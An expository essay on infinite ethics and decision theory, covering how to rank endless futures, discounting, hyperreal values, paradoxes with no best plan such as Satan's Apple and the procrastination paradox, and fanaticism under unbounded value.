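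Cain compared the sphere of suffering with its mirror image, in which people are happy inside the sphere and suffer outside it. The sphere of suffering is better if we count by times, because at every moment infinitely many people are happy and only finitely many suffer. But it is worse if we count by persons, because every person in it has an infinitely bad life.

The conflict can also arise without immortality. Askell describes two futures that contain the same people. In the first, each generation has three people with welfare 1. In the second, the people are spread across more generations, each with one person at welfare 2. The first future has 3 units of welfare per generation instead of 2, yet everyone is worse off in it.

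Askell concludes that persons are the right value locations, because ethics is about people rather than the pattern of welfare across space and time. This view has a high price, which Wilkinson illustrates with an infinite line of people. In a world we can call Half, every second person dies. In Fifth, every fifth person dies. All the survivors have equally good lives, so Fifth seems clearly better. The argument that it is not goes as follows:

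1. Infinitely many people die only in Half, infinitely many die only in Fifth, infinitely many die in both and infinitely many die in neither. Because all four groups are infinite, we can move the same people around the line to make two new worlds, Half* and Fifth*, with the same patterns of deaths as before.
2. We can choose the moves so that Half* is better than Fifth for some people and worse for nobody, and Half is better than Fifth* for some people and worse for nobody. By Pareto, Half* is better than Fifth, and Half is better than Fifth*.
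3. The new pair of worlds differs from the old pair only in who stands where. If Fifth is at least as good as Half, then Fifth* is at least as good as Half*.
4. Fifth would then be at least as good as Half, which is better than Fifth*, which is at least as good as Half*, which is better than Fifth. Fifth would be better than itself.

A similar rearrangement shows that Half cannot be at least as good as Fifth, so the two worlds are incomparable. Askell accepts this conclusion and extends it to most pairs of infinite worlds. The argument relies on Pareto for persons, transitivity, and two assumptions that are hard to deny: a ranking should not depend on who occupies which place, and people could have occupied different places.

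Wilkinson thinks a moral theory fails if it cannot prefer Fifth to Half, so he applies the Pareto principle to positions in space and time instead of to persons. Survivors are more densely packed in Fifth, so as any region grows, Fifth's total eventually exceeds Half's and stays higher. The drawback is that choosing a world that is better for everyone in it can be wrong.

A rule based on positions also requires a choice of units, and different choices can lead to opposite verdicts. If a region grows through space and time together, we need to decide how many feet are equivalent to a year. In Cain's example, if a year is equivalent to ten feet, almost all of the growing region after the sphere appears lies outside the sphere, where people are happy. If a year is equivalent to a tenth of a foot, about three-quarters of it lies inside, where they suffer.

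The side effects of ordinary acts create a harder problem. Wilkinson imagines Rita, who can either finish an article that will save several lives or watch television. Either choice will slightly change when other people travel and meet, and so which children are born, with random consequences that never end. The difference between the two running totals therefore behaves like the position of someone who steps left or right at random for ever. It keeps returning to zero, however many lives Rita saves at the start, so neither outcome stays ahead.

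Wilkinson adds up the area between the two running totals, which gives more weight to a large or lasting lead. If a family that celebrates Christmas for ever moves house once, the two futures seem equally good, and this rule ranks them as equal. Wilkinson argues that the rule also works for Rita, because the area almost certainly grows beyond any fixed bound. But a verdict also requires the area to stay on one side of zero. Later steps of the walk eventually outweigh any earlier lead, so with probability 1 the area keeps swinging between huge positive and negative values. The improved rule therefore gives no verdict on Rita's choice either, and positions lose much of their advantage over persons. Rita could still compare the chances that each act creates instead of its actual outcome, since the random consequences are as likely to be good as bad.

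### Discounting and its relatives

Pure time discounting gives value less weight just because it comes later. This is different from allowing for the risk that people will not be there to enjoy it. If the weight falls by 1 per cent a year, an endless stream of 1 unit a year is worth 100 units and a stream of 2 units a year is worth 200. Any streams with bounded yearly values can then be compared by ordinary arithmetic.

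In 1928 Frank Ramsey called discounting the future "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination, as *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020) recounts. At 1 per cent a year, one life today counts for as much as about 23,000 lives a thousand years from now. Discounting violates even finite anonymity, and it doesn't help with a universe that is infinite in space unless we also discount for distance.

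Tjalling Koopmans gave a more principled case for discounting in 1960. He looked for a ranking with four properties:

- It is continuous.
- It responds to a change in a single period.
- What happens in one period does not affect how we rank the possibilities for the others.
- It is stationary, so that if two streams share a first period, removing it and bringing everything else forward does not change which stream is better.

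Askell notes that no ranking with all four properties satisfies finite anonymity. With slightly stronger independence between periods, the ranking must be a discounted sum.

The weak point in the case is continuity, which someone who cares about totals has no reason to accept. It treats two streams as close whenever they differ only slightly on each day, even though a difference of a thousandth of a unit every day adds up to an infinite amount.

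*Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* describes another drawback, called dictatorship of the present. If yearly values are bounded and one stream is better than another, there is a date after which nothing that happens to later generations can change that ranking. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, everything after the first thousand years can contribute at most 0.0043 per cent of the maximum possible total.

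Long-run averages have the opposite fault. They correctly rank 2 a day above 1 a day but give no weight to any finite period. A billion years of misery followed by endless happiness has the same average as happiness from the start. Some streams have no long-run average. If a stream alternates between good periods worth 1 a day and neutral periods worth 0, and each period lasts twice as long as the one before, its running average swings between about one-third and two-thirds forever.

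Graciela Chichilnisky combined the two approaches in the 1990s by adding a discounted sum to a second term for the infinitely distant future, such as the level at which a stream settles. According to *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, only a mixture of this kind is continuous, satisfies strong Pareto, treats periods as separable and avoids dictatorship of the present. But it gives far less weight to a distant improvement that eventually ends, however long it lasts, than to an endless one. Suppose the two terms have equal weight, the discount rate is 1 per cent a year, and we could raise welfare from 0.5 to 1 starting a thousand years from now. An endless improvement would be worth more than 20,000 times as much as one that lasted a billion years.

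Adam Jonsson and Mark Voorneveld proposed in 2018 that we calculate the discounted difference between two streams and then let the discount rate fall towards zero. Suppose each day has δ times the weight of the day before. The difference between 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … is then

1 − δ + δ² − δ³ + … = 1/(1 + δ),

which approaches ½ as δ approaches 1. A day's delay in this stream therefore costs half a unit. The method treats any finite number of dates impartially and settles some cases that overtaking cannot, but it breaks Lauwers's condition on rearranging days within blocks. It also leaves some streams unranked. If two streams take turns to be worth 1 a day while the other is worth 0, and each turn lasts twice as long as the one before, the discounted difference keeps changing sign as the rate falls.

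### Infinite numbers

Another approach, used by Ord, is to measure value in hyperreals, a number system that includes infinite and infinitely small numbers as well as ordinary ones. Ord represents a stream's value by the whole sequence of its running totals. One unit a day for ever gives the totals 1, 2, 3, …, which define an infinite number, ω. Two units a day are worth 2ω, and one unit every day except the first is worth ω − 1. If only days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on are good, the stream is worth about √ω, which is infinite but far smaller than ω.

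Ordinary discounting gives later dates less weight, and an average ignores the loss of a single day. Valuing futures with hyperreal numbers avoids both problems. A loss on any date, with no gain elsewhere, lowers the total (strong Pareto), and swapping the values of finitely many dates leaves it unchanged (finite anonymity). The totals can also be used to measure how much better one endless future is than another. Ord argues that this removes a common reason for discounting or for capping value.

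The difficulty is deciding when two sequences stand for the same number. They do if they agree on a "large" set of days, and a mathematical object called an ultrafilter determines which sets are large. Any set that leaves out only finitely many days is large, but the ultrafilter also determines, for example, whether the set of odd days or the set of even days is large. The stream 1, −2, 3, −4, … has running totals of 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. It is worth (ω + 1)/2, which is infinitely good, if the set of odd days is large, but −ω/2, which is infinitely bad, if the set of even days is large.

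Nobody can fully specify an ultrafilter of this kind, so choosing one would make the ranking complete but arbitrary. Ord instead accepts only the rankings that hold on every ultrafilter, which are exactly the rankings that overtaking gives. Used this way, the hyperreals add a measure of size but no new rankings. They also require a starting point, which time may have but space does not.

The rules all prefer 2 a day to 1 a day, but they disagree about streams that differ less.

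| Rule | 1, 1, 1, 1, … or 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … or 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, … or 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict overtaking | the stream starting with 1 | no verdict | no verdict |
| Discounting at a fixed rate | the stream starting with 1 | the stream starting with 1 | the stream starting with 1 |
| Long-run average | equal | equal | equal |
| Discounting with a rate that falls to zero | the stream starting with 1 | the stream starting with 1 | equal |
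| Hyperreals with a chosen ultrafilter | the stream starting with 1 | the stream starting with 1, or equal | depends on the ultrafilter |

### Accepting that some futures are incomparable

The remaining option is to accept that some pairs of endless futures cannot be ranked, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. Wilkinson finds this tolerable for exotic pairs of worlds but not for choices that people actually face. By that standard, Rita's case is a serious problem, because nearly every act has random effects on later generations.

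Incomparability also has a drawback. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) relies on two principles. The first is that one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than one of the other's. The second is that a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

Suppose a surgeon's life and a poet's life are incomparable, and remain so if the surgeon's life becomes slightly better. A coin toss will decide two children's careers. In the first lottery, both become surgeons with slightly better lives or both become poets. In the second, one becomes an ordinary surgeon and the other a poet, and the coin decides which. Each child has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, but the surgeon's life is better in the first, so the first lottery is better for each child.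 Yet none of its outcomes seems better than any outcome of the second, because whichever two outcomes we compare, at least one child has a surgeon's life in one and a poet's life in the other. Anyone who accepts incomparable lives has to reject one of the two principles or explain why one of the first lottery's outcomes is better.

Tarsney and Wilkinson accept that some infinite worlds must be incomparable. They add that if this incomparability turned out to be widespread in practice, that would be a good reason to abandon the additive view of value that leads to it. But giving up addition might not help, since theories based on average welfare or equality have similar difficulties when the number of people is infinite.

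## Is there a best plan when there is no last day?

Even if we could rank every endless future, there might be no best one. Imagine a fund worth 100 units of enjoyment that grows by 2 per cent a year, and whose owner, who will live for ever, can spend it only once. It is worth about 724 units in year 100 and about 40 billion in year 1,000. Whatever date the owner chooses, waiting another year would have been better. But never spending the fund yields nothing, which is worse than spending it on any date. Every plan has a finite value, so we can rank them all, but no plan is best.

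Cliff Landesman's "When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?" (1995) applies the puzzle to charity. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) cite it as a realistic variant in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. Trustees whose money grows faster than the cost of helping people can always help more of them by waiting. Only 8 to 10 per cent of foundations decide to close, according to the Aspen Institute. A foundation that stays open can give away part of its money every year, but this doesn't remove the paradox. If one trust spends 1 per cent of its fund each year and an identical trust spends 0.5 per cent, the second trust will have given away more in total after about 200 years and will stay ahead from then on, so its plan is better by the overtaking rule. Spending 0.25 per cent is better still, and the same goes for ever lower rates, except that a trust that spends nothing helps nobody.

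In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock invented a simpler case, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. Unlike ordinary fine wine, which improves for a while and then goes bad, a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving for ever. When should its owner drink it?

The answer depends on how the wine improves. If its quality on day n is 1 − 1/n, no day is best, but someone who drinks it on day 1,000 misses only a thousandth of the possible enjoyment. With the fund, every date falls far short of what is possible, because waiting another 35 years always doubles its value.

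Roy Sorensen argued that if no option is best, every choice is irrational. Pollock and many others disagree. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that God offers you any finite lifespan you name. If the value of a life has a ceiling, they advise you to name a very large number of years. If its value keeps growing in proportion to its length, they think we can only rank the choices, so that asking for two years is more rational than asking for one, and three is more rational still.

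### The splurge that never comes

Economists met the same problem when they asked how much a society should save. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* (1965), Koopmans examined a society that divides its output between consumption and new capital. Each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before, and each extra unit of consumption adds less welfare. If the population stays constant, a best plan exists even though the future is endless and every generation counts equally. Koopmans avoided infinite totals by comparing each plan with the "golden rule", the highest consumption per head that the economy can sustain for ever. Under the best plan, a society that starts poor saves until it approaches that level, and then stays there.

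A growing population changes the result. Suppose it grows by 3 per cent a year and every person counts equally. At the golden rule, capital also earns 3 per cent a year. If a million people each give up a loaf of bread, any later generation can then have an extra loaf per person, which is 19 million loaves after a century and about 370 million after two. Every generation does more good by passing the bread on than by eating it, so nobody ever eats it. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, quotes Koopmans, who called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

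In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans (1975) pointed out that if population grows at 3 per cent, a best plan exists only if the discount rate is at least 3 per cent. At exactly that rate, discounting cancels the growth, so each generation has equal weight and each person in a later, larger generation counts for less. Stopping the calculation after a century doesn't help, because the plan then runs down the capital for a burst of consumption just before the cut-off, which he called irrational and arbitrary.

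Koopmans concluded in the 1965 paper that an open-ended future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". He meant that anyone who weights welfare by population must discount. But that follows only if an acceptable ethical principle must always identify a best plan. Someone could instead give everyone equal weight and accept that, for a society like this one, every plan can be improved.

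Shiell restores a best plan by ruling out any plan under which consumption ever falls. Consumption always falls after a splurge, so there is no longer any reason to save for one. Under the best remaining plan, consumption rises steadily to the golden-rule level. This violates the Pareto principle, because later generations must not consume more than that level, even if the extra would harm nobody.

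A best plan can also be missing because the lead in running totals keeps switching between plans. Fabbri, Faggian and Freni (2016), in *Non-Existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time*, describe an economy with two kinds of capital that can circle its golden rule for ever. If the economy starts near the golden rule, no plan is best by the overtaking criterion, but there is a plan that no rival permanently beats by a fixed margin.

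### Sensible steps to disaster

When there is no last day, choosing the better option at each step can lead to a terrible outcome. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a man in Purgatory whom God offers a day in Hell followed by two days in Heaven, after which he will return to Purgatory forever. He accepts. As the day in Hell ends, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. He accepts again, and God makes the same offer at the end of every day. Each deal would improve his afterlife if it were the last one he accepted, but he accepts them all and spends eternity in Hell.

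His mistake is to judge each offer without asking what he will do about the later ones. The owner of the fund can avoid that mistake and still have no stable policy. If she expects to wait every year, she should spend now, because otherwise she will never spend the money. If she expects to spend next year, she should wait. If she expects to decide by tossing a coin each year, waiting has an expected value about 4 per cent higher than spending now. She has a reason today to break any rule she expects to follow that treats every year alike.

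Looking ahead doesn't help either in the case Arntzenius and colleagues call Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces, and Eve may take any number of them. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden. Her first priority is to stay, and her second is to eat as much apple as possible. Satan tells her to think about piece 1 alone. If she takes finitely many of the others, piece 1 gives her more apple at no risk. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will lose the Garden anyway and may as well have the extra piece. The same argument works for every piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

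If Eve makes all her choices at once, Satan's argument fails. If she had finitely many selections to choose from, at least one would be best, and it would have to include piece 1, since adding that piece would improve any selection without it. But she has infinitely many, and none is best. She can reject Satan's advice and take some large finite number of pieces, although one more would always have been better.

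If she chooses piece by piece, the outcome depends on whether she can bind herself, that is, make a commitment she cannot later break. If she can, she might commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. An ordinary resolution to stop there is useless, because piece 1,000,001 will look as attractive as all the others. If she can't bind herself and knows that each choice has no effect on later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is "rationally required to eject herself from the Garden". They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others, so he does best for Eve by recommending that she take piece 37. On their view, Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself, not because she reasons badly.

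The commitment has to be perfect. If Eve resolves to refuse every piece but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of lapsing each time, she is practically certain to take infinitely many.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects the principle behind this defence, that we should not blame a decision rule for disasters that happen only to people who cannot bind themselves. The principle does seem too generous. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink they started with, but less money. Philosophers usually take vulnerability to this trap, known as a money pump, as a sign of irrational preferences, yet a person who could bind themselves in advance would escape it too. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* points out that Eve is open to a similar trap although her preferences have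 no obvious defect. It traces the trouble to a jump in value at infinity. Each extra piece makes her better off, but taking them all is far worse than taking any finite number.

### Trusting a later self

Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox comes from agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, including possible AI systems. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains it with an agent that wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. At each step, the agent can press the button or wait and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that someone will press it later. The button gets pressed in both cases, so it concludes that waiting is harmless. The agent reasons the same way at every step, so nobody ever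 presses the button.

Unlike the owner of the fund, the agent loses nothing by acting at once. It fails because it trusts its later selves. Fallenstein and Soares consider agents that depart from a safe default only if they can prove that the alternative is at least as good. To trust a successor that uses the same rules of proof, such an agent needs an axiom that whatever those rules prove is true. The axiom implies that the rules are consistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. A system with the axiom is therefore inconsistent and can prove anything, including that waiting is fine. Without the axiom, the agent presses the button, but it can't justify even an obviously safe change to its own program.

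They discuss two partial remedies. One uses a descending series of proof systems, each of which lets an agent trust only the system below it. An agent that starts seven levels up can justify seven changes to itself, but at the bottom it can't trust any successor. The other remedy discounts future value, so everything after a given date can add only a small, known amount. The agent can then check its successors' claims by looking at finite stretches of the future, and it can justify an unlimited series of changes.

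*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that the paradox also arises with probabilities in place of formal proof. Each agent in an endless series must press the button unless it is certain that a later one will. All of them can consistently be certain of this while none of them presses. One commenter compared this to a proof by induction that lacks a first case, and noted that any end to the series would remove the problem.

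### What restores a best date

A known end also gives the owner of the fund a best plan. If she must spend it by year 100, it is best to spend it in year 100. The deadline has to be real, however, because one that planners choose for convenience produces Koopmans's arbitrary splurge.

A ceiling on returns allows a best plan if the fund can reach it. A fund that grows at 2 per cent a year until it is a thousand times its original size gets there after about 349 years, and waiting longer gains nothing. Pollock's wine could have a ceiling and still have no best day, because it might approach perfection without ever reaching it. In the growth model of *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025), a sufficiently patient planner facing a cap on capital invests until the economy reaches the cap, in finite time, and then keeps consumption steady. Robert Dorfman, discussing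 Koopmans's 1965 paper, similarly suggested that some of the problems of an infinite horizon may disappear if extra capital eventually adds too little to be worth maintaining.

A society living on a fixed stock also has a best plan, which includes the society's own end. Koopmans considered a resource that people need to survive and can neither replace nor fully recycle. The more each person uses, the sooner the last generation comes. Without discounting, the best plan gives everyone the same amount, the amount that yields the most welfare per unit of the resource. For example, suppose each person's welfare is √r − 1, where r is how much of the resource they use and r = 1 is bare subsistence. Welfare per unit is highest at r = 4, so a stock that could keep people barely alive for 4,000 years should instead support them at four times subsistence for 1,000.

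Risk can also fix a best date. Suppose that the gain from waiting t years grows as t³, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space in all directions, and that the civilisation faces a constant hazard rate h, the yearly chance that it comes to an end. It survives t years with probability e^(−ht), so its expected gain is

t³e^(−ht).

The slope of this curve is t²(3 − ht)e^(−ht), which is positive before t = 3/h and negative afterwards, so the best date is t = 3/h. With a hazard of one in a million a year, that is three million years away.

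| Years of waiting | Gain if it survives | Chance of surviving | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 2 million | 8 | 14% | 1.08 |
| 3 million | 27 | 5% | 1.34 |
| 4 million | 64 | 1.8% | 1.17 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

The best plan therefore has a 95 per cent chance of ending in nothing. Acting a million years too early or too late reduces the expected gain by less than a fifth.

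The same hazard makes almost no difference to a fund that grows by 2 per cent a year, because steady percentage growth eventually exceeds any power of t. Waiting is always better when the hazard is one in a million, but the owner should spend immediately when it is 3 per cent.

The result also depends on knowing that the hazard never disappears. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the hazard is zero, and otherwise it is one in a million a year. The expected gain still peaks near three million years and then falls. But it later rises again, passes the earlier peak after about 11 million years, and grows without limit, so there is no best date.

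### Do these puzzles count against endless futures?

There may be no best option when the options keep improving without limit, just as there is no largest whole number. This can happen even when every option is finite, as when God offers a person any finite lifespan. An endless future can also have a best plan, as it does for Koopmans's society of constant size. The lack of a best plan is therefore no reason to think that endless futures are impossible or worthless.

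Accepting a "good enough" plan is reasonable where value has a ceiling, because we can get as close to the ceiling as we like. Where value has no ceiling, any threshold is arbitrary, and an owner who is content with 724 units could have had twice as many 35 years later. But choosing an arbitrary date is still far better than never spending. Caps and discounting make the choice easier by assuming that value has a ceiling or that distant events count for less and less. A participant in the discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* asked whether a wonderful civilisation that lasted for some finite time could be almost as good as one that lasted for ever. Anyone who resolves the paradox by discounting assumes that it could.

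In practice, physical limits would probably stop the store from growing for as long as the owner was willing to wait. A store of one joule that grew by 2 per cent a year would exceed the mass-energy of the Milky Way in about 6,900 years.

The exception is a universe in which dark energy fades to zero. There, a joule can erase more bits the later a civilisation uses it, much as Pollock's wine keeps improving. If the civilisation could keep cooling and survive, it could use half of its remaining energy each time the temperature halved, rather than postponing everything, and erase the same number of bits each time, for ever. Using a third each time would eventually give a larger running total, and a quarter would give a still larger one. No schedule would be best, but all of these would allow endless thought.

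## Does a small chance of an infinite future outweigh everything else?

Nobody knows today whether an endless future is possible, so most acts can only change its probability. Infinite value then creates two opposite problems for our decisions. If the universe already contains infinite good, saving a life leaves the total unchanged, and nothing we do seems to matter. Bostrom called this "infinitarian paralysis" in "Infinite Ethics" (2011). But if an act might bring about infinite good, the slightest chance of success seems to outweigh any finite benefit, a problem known as fanaticism.

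### How most of an infinite universe drops out

When we know what each act will do, we can escape paralysis by adding up differences instead of totals. Tarsney and Wilkinson extend this method to uncertain acts. For each location and each level of value it might have, we take the probability of that level under act A, subtract its probability under act B, and multiply the result by the level. Act A is better if

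Σ v × [P_A(location l has value v) − P_B(location l has value v)] > 0,

where the sum covers every value v and every location l. As before, the order of adding must make no difference. In their example, a fair coin decides the outcome of each act.

| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Each later location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A, heads | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Act A, tails | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
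| Act B, heads | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Act B, tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value, A minus B | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Every later location has an equal chance of having value 1 or 0 under either act, so the later locations don't affect the comparison. Over the first three locations, A has an expected value of 3 and B has 2, so A is better, even though infinite value might follow either act.

A location can drop out of the sum even if our choice affects it. Suppose some distant people will be happy under one act if a coin lands heads, and under another if it lands tails. Our choice helps determine what happens to them, but their chances of being happy are the same either way. The same reasoning can apply to Rita, whose decision to finish her article or watch television has random effects on every later generation. If those effects are equally likely at each location whatever she chooses, only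 the lives she can expect to save remain in the sum.

The same reasoning applies to Boltzmann brains. Sandberg and Manheim hold that we cannot affect them at all, while Tarsney and Wilkinson need only a weaker claim. Slight changes in gravity or electric fields today may well affect which brains form and what they experience. But nobody can predict how, so a brain with a given experience at a given place and time is as likely after one act as after another.

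This argument needs the probabilities to be exactly equal. If one act made each of infinitely many happy brains more likely by even 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the expected gain would be infinite and would outweigh anything we could do for people alive now. Tarsney and Wilkinson don't prove that the probabilities are equal, but they say it is very hard to see how our evidence could favour one act over another in this way. That seems right for ordinary acts.

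A critic might object that this method gives future locations the same standing as present ones, which suggests eternalism, the view that past, present and future all exist in one fixed block. If the future already exists, the critic says, we can't affect any of it, so it makes no sense to separate the part we can affect from the rest. But we can affect the future without changing it from one thing into another. Later events only need to depend on what we do now, as getting wet depends on leaving an umbrella at home, and they can do so in a fixed block too. If the objection worked, it would count equally against taking medicine to prevent tomorrow's headache. Giving future welfare equal weight is also a judgement about its importance, so someone who thinks the future isn't yet real can still care as much about next century's pain as about today's.

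### Acts with infinite stakes

The harder cases are acts that predictably change the prospects of infinitely many locations. Our descendants might create new universes or perform infinitely many computations, and anything that helps humanity survive makes this slightly more likely. Such cases also arise under evidential decision theory, which judges an act by the outcomes it is evidence for, whether or not it causes them. In an infinite universe, infinitely many people may be almost exactly like you, and your decision to help someone is evidence that they will decide the same way.

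Some of these cases are easy. If everyone in an infinite population would have a good life, raising the chance that it exists from 50 to 51 per cent is an improvement at every location. Suppose instead that the population has a 10 per cent chance of existing whatever we do. An act raises the chance that everyone in it has a life worth 2 from 5 to 5.1 per cent and lowers the chance that everyone has a life worth 1 from 5 to 4.9 per cent. The act plainly makes things better, but the sum has no definite value because it contains infinitely many positive terms and infinitely many negative ones. Tarsney and Wilkinson solve the problem by measuring each life from a baseline of 1, which leaves only the positive terms.

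They leave three kinds of case open:

- An act makes it more likely that a population will exist with infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones.
- Two acts would lead to infinite populations made up of different people.
- An act makes an infinite society more equal, so that half its members have lives worth 3 instead of 2, and the other half have lives worth 4 instead of 6.

In these cases both the gains and the losses are infinite, and changing the baseline does not help, so the options may be incomparable. When the method does give a verdict, it leads to fanaticism: even an extra trillionth of a percentage point of probability for an infinite population of good lives outweighs every finite benefit.

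### The Lifespan Dilemma

Fanaticism can arise without any infinite value. In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, Yudkowsky imagines that you have a 20 per cent chance of dying within the hour and an 80 per cent chance of living for 10^(10¹⁰) years, a number with about ten billion digits. A being called Omega offers to lengthen that life to 10^(10^(10¹⁰)) years if you pay a penny and accept a cut of one part in a million in your chance of survival, from 80 to 79.99992 per cent. Omega then repeats the offer for free. Each time, the new lifespan is 10 to the power of the old one, and your chance of survival falls by another one part in a million.

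Each offer looks like a bargain, but after about 690,000 trades your chance of survival has dropped to 40 per cent. After about 2.3 billion it is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so you will almost certainly die within the hour. If you survive, the number of years you live will be a tower of exponents made of 2,302,360,800 tens. Omega now offers to give you back your original gamble for another penny, and you gladly accept, having paid two cents in total to end up where you began.

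The dilemma arises even if value grows only as the logarithm of lifespan, so that each extra year is worth less than the one before. The first trade still raises the value from 10¹⁰ to 10^(10¹⁰). Yudkowsky, who admitted that the dilemma confused him, based it on an argument by Wei Dai. Dai had pointed out that if the value of a longer life has no limit, a sufficiently long one is worth almost any risk of death. Yudkowsky added the small steps, so anyone who rejects the final gamble has to reject some particular trade along the way.

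### Timid, reckless or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) turn the puzzle into a general result in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their version, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket good for ten years with probability 0.999, then for one good for a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 693 trades, the ticket has about an even chance of working. After 50,000, the chance is below one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

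Any theory that ranks such gambles must have at least one of three properties:

- A timid theory sometimes allows us to refuse any increase in a payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny fall in its probability.
- A reckless theory tells us to give up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
- An intransitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

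If every trade is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. A theory that ranks gambles by expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't change this. Even a person who gives a one-in-a-million chance only a billionth of the weight of a certainty will take it if the prize is valuable enough. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set intransitivity aside. It would leave people open to schemes like Omega's, in which they pay for a series of trades that returns them to where they started.

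Timidity has implausible consequences even when the payoff was unlikely from the start. Suppose a raffle has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A new version would save 10,000, except that one winning ticket in a hundred is faulty and would save only 999. This version seems much better. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 with a faulty ticket, and the one after that saves a million, or 997. After a thousand such improvements, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody otherwise. A timid theory implies that, for some raffle of this kind, the final version is not better than the original.

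Timidity also makes our decisions depend on places we cannot influence. Take the earlier bounded function 1 − 2^(−n/N), on which N units of good bring us halfway to the ceiling. Suppose that, whatever we do, a distant galaxy has a small probability p of containing 50N units of good and is otherwise empty. One act has a probability of p divided by a trillion of creating 50N units here, and would succeed only if the galaxy is empty. Another has probability p of creating a trillion times as much, but only if the galaxy is full. The second act seems far better, yet it scores about 1,100 times lower, because its benefits arrive when value is already near the ceiling. Uncertainty about distant good can therefore reverse the ranking of our options as well as shrink their value.

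Wilkinson defends fanaticism partly on these grounds in "In Defence of Fanaticism" (2022). He imagines a donor who can either pay for bed nets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the distant future. The research will almost certainly fail, but it might allow vast numbers of happy minds to live long after the stars have died. Wilkinson argues that anyone who always prefers the certain benefit must let distant events that their choice cannot affect influence the decision. They may also have to prefer one option while knowing that they would prefer the other whatever they learned about those events. He thinks accepting fanaticism is better.

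### What goes wrong when value has no ceiling

Accepting fanaticism also creates problems, because unbounded value conflicts with some very basic principles of choice. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a short proof in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022). Suppose there is an endless series of prizes, each so much better than the one before that you would always swap a prize for a coin toss between nothing and the next prize.

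1. Consider a game that gives you nothing with probability 1/2, prize 1 with probability 1/4, prize 2 with probability 1/8, and so on.
2. Replace "nothing" with a coin toss between nothing and prize 1. Replace prize 1 with a coin toss between nothing and prize 2, prize 2 with a coin toss between nothing and prize 3, and so on. Every replacement is an improvement, so the new game should be better.
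3. In the new game, the chance of prize 1 is half of 1/2, or 1/4. The chance of prize 2 is half of 1/4, or 1/8. All the other chances are also the same as before, so the new game is the old one, and it is better than itself.

The conflict is worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose a game has a 1/2 chance of an outcome worth +1, a 1/4 chance of one worth −3, a 1/8 chance of one worth +9, a 1/16 chance of one worth −27, and so on. Weighted by their chances, these are worth +1/2, −3/4, +9/8, −27/16 and so on. If we pair each good outcome with the bad one that follows it, every pair has a negative total, so the game looks worse than nothing. If we set the first good outcome aside and pair each bad outcome with the good one that follows it, every pair has a positive total, so the game looks better than nothing.

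*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows how someone with such preferences can lose money. Lin values every dollar equally. She has a ticket that pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected payout, so she would not sell the ticket for any finite sum. A stranger offers to swap it for a similar ticket, based on different tosses, and add $100. The journey to make the swap costs $50, which is less than the added $100, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. She doesn't know the result of her own ticket, and it seems worth more than the $116 she would now get from the swap, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever finite amount the other ticket had paid, so she could have foreseen the loss.

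Russell and Isaacs trace the problem to a principle that Lin violates. If one option is at least as good as another given every possible answer to some question, it should be at least as good overall, even when the question has infinitely many answers. Lin prefers the stranger's ticket whatever her own pays, and prefers her own whatever the stranger's pays.

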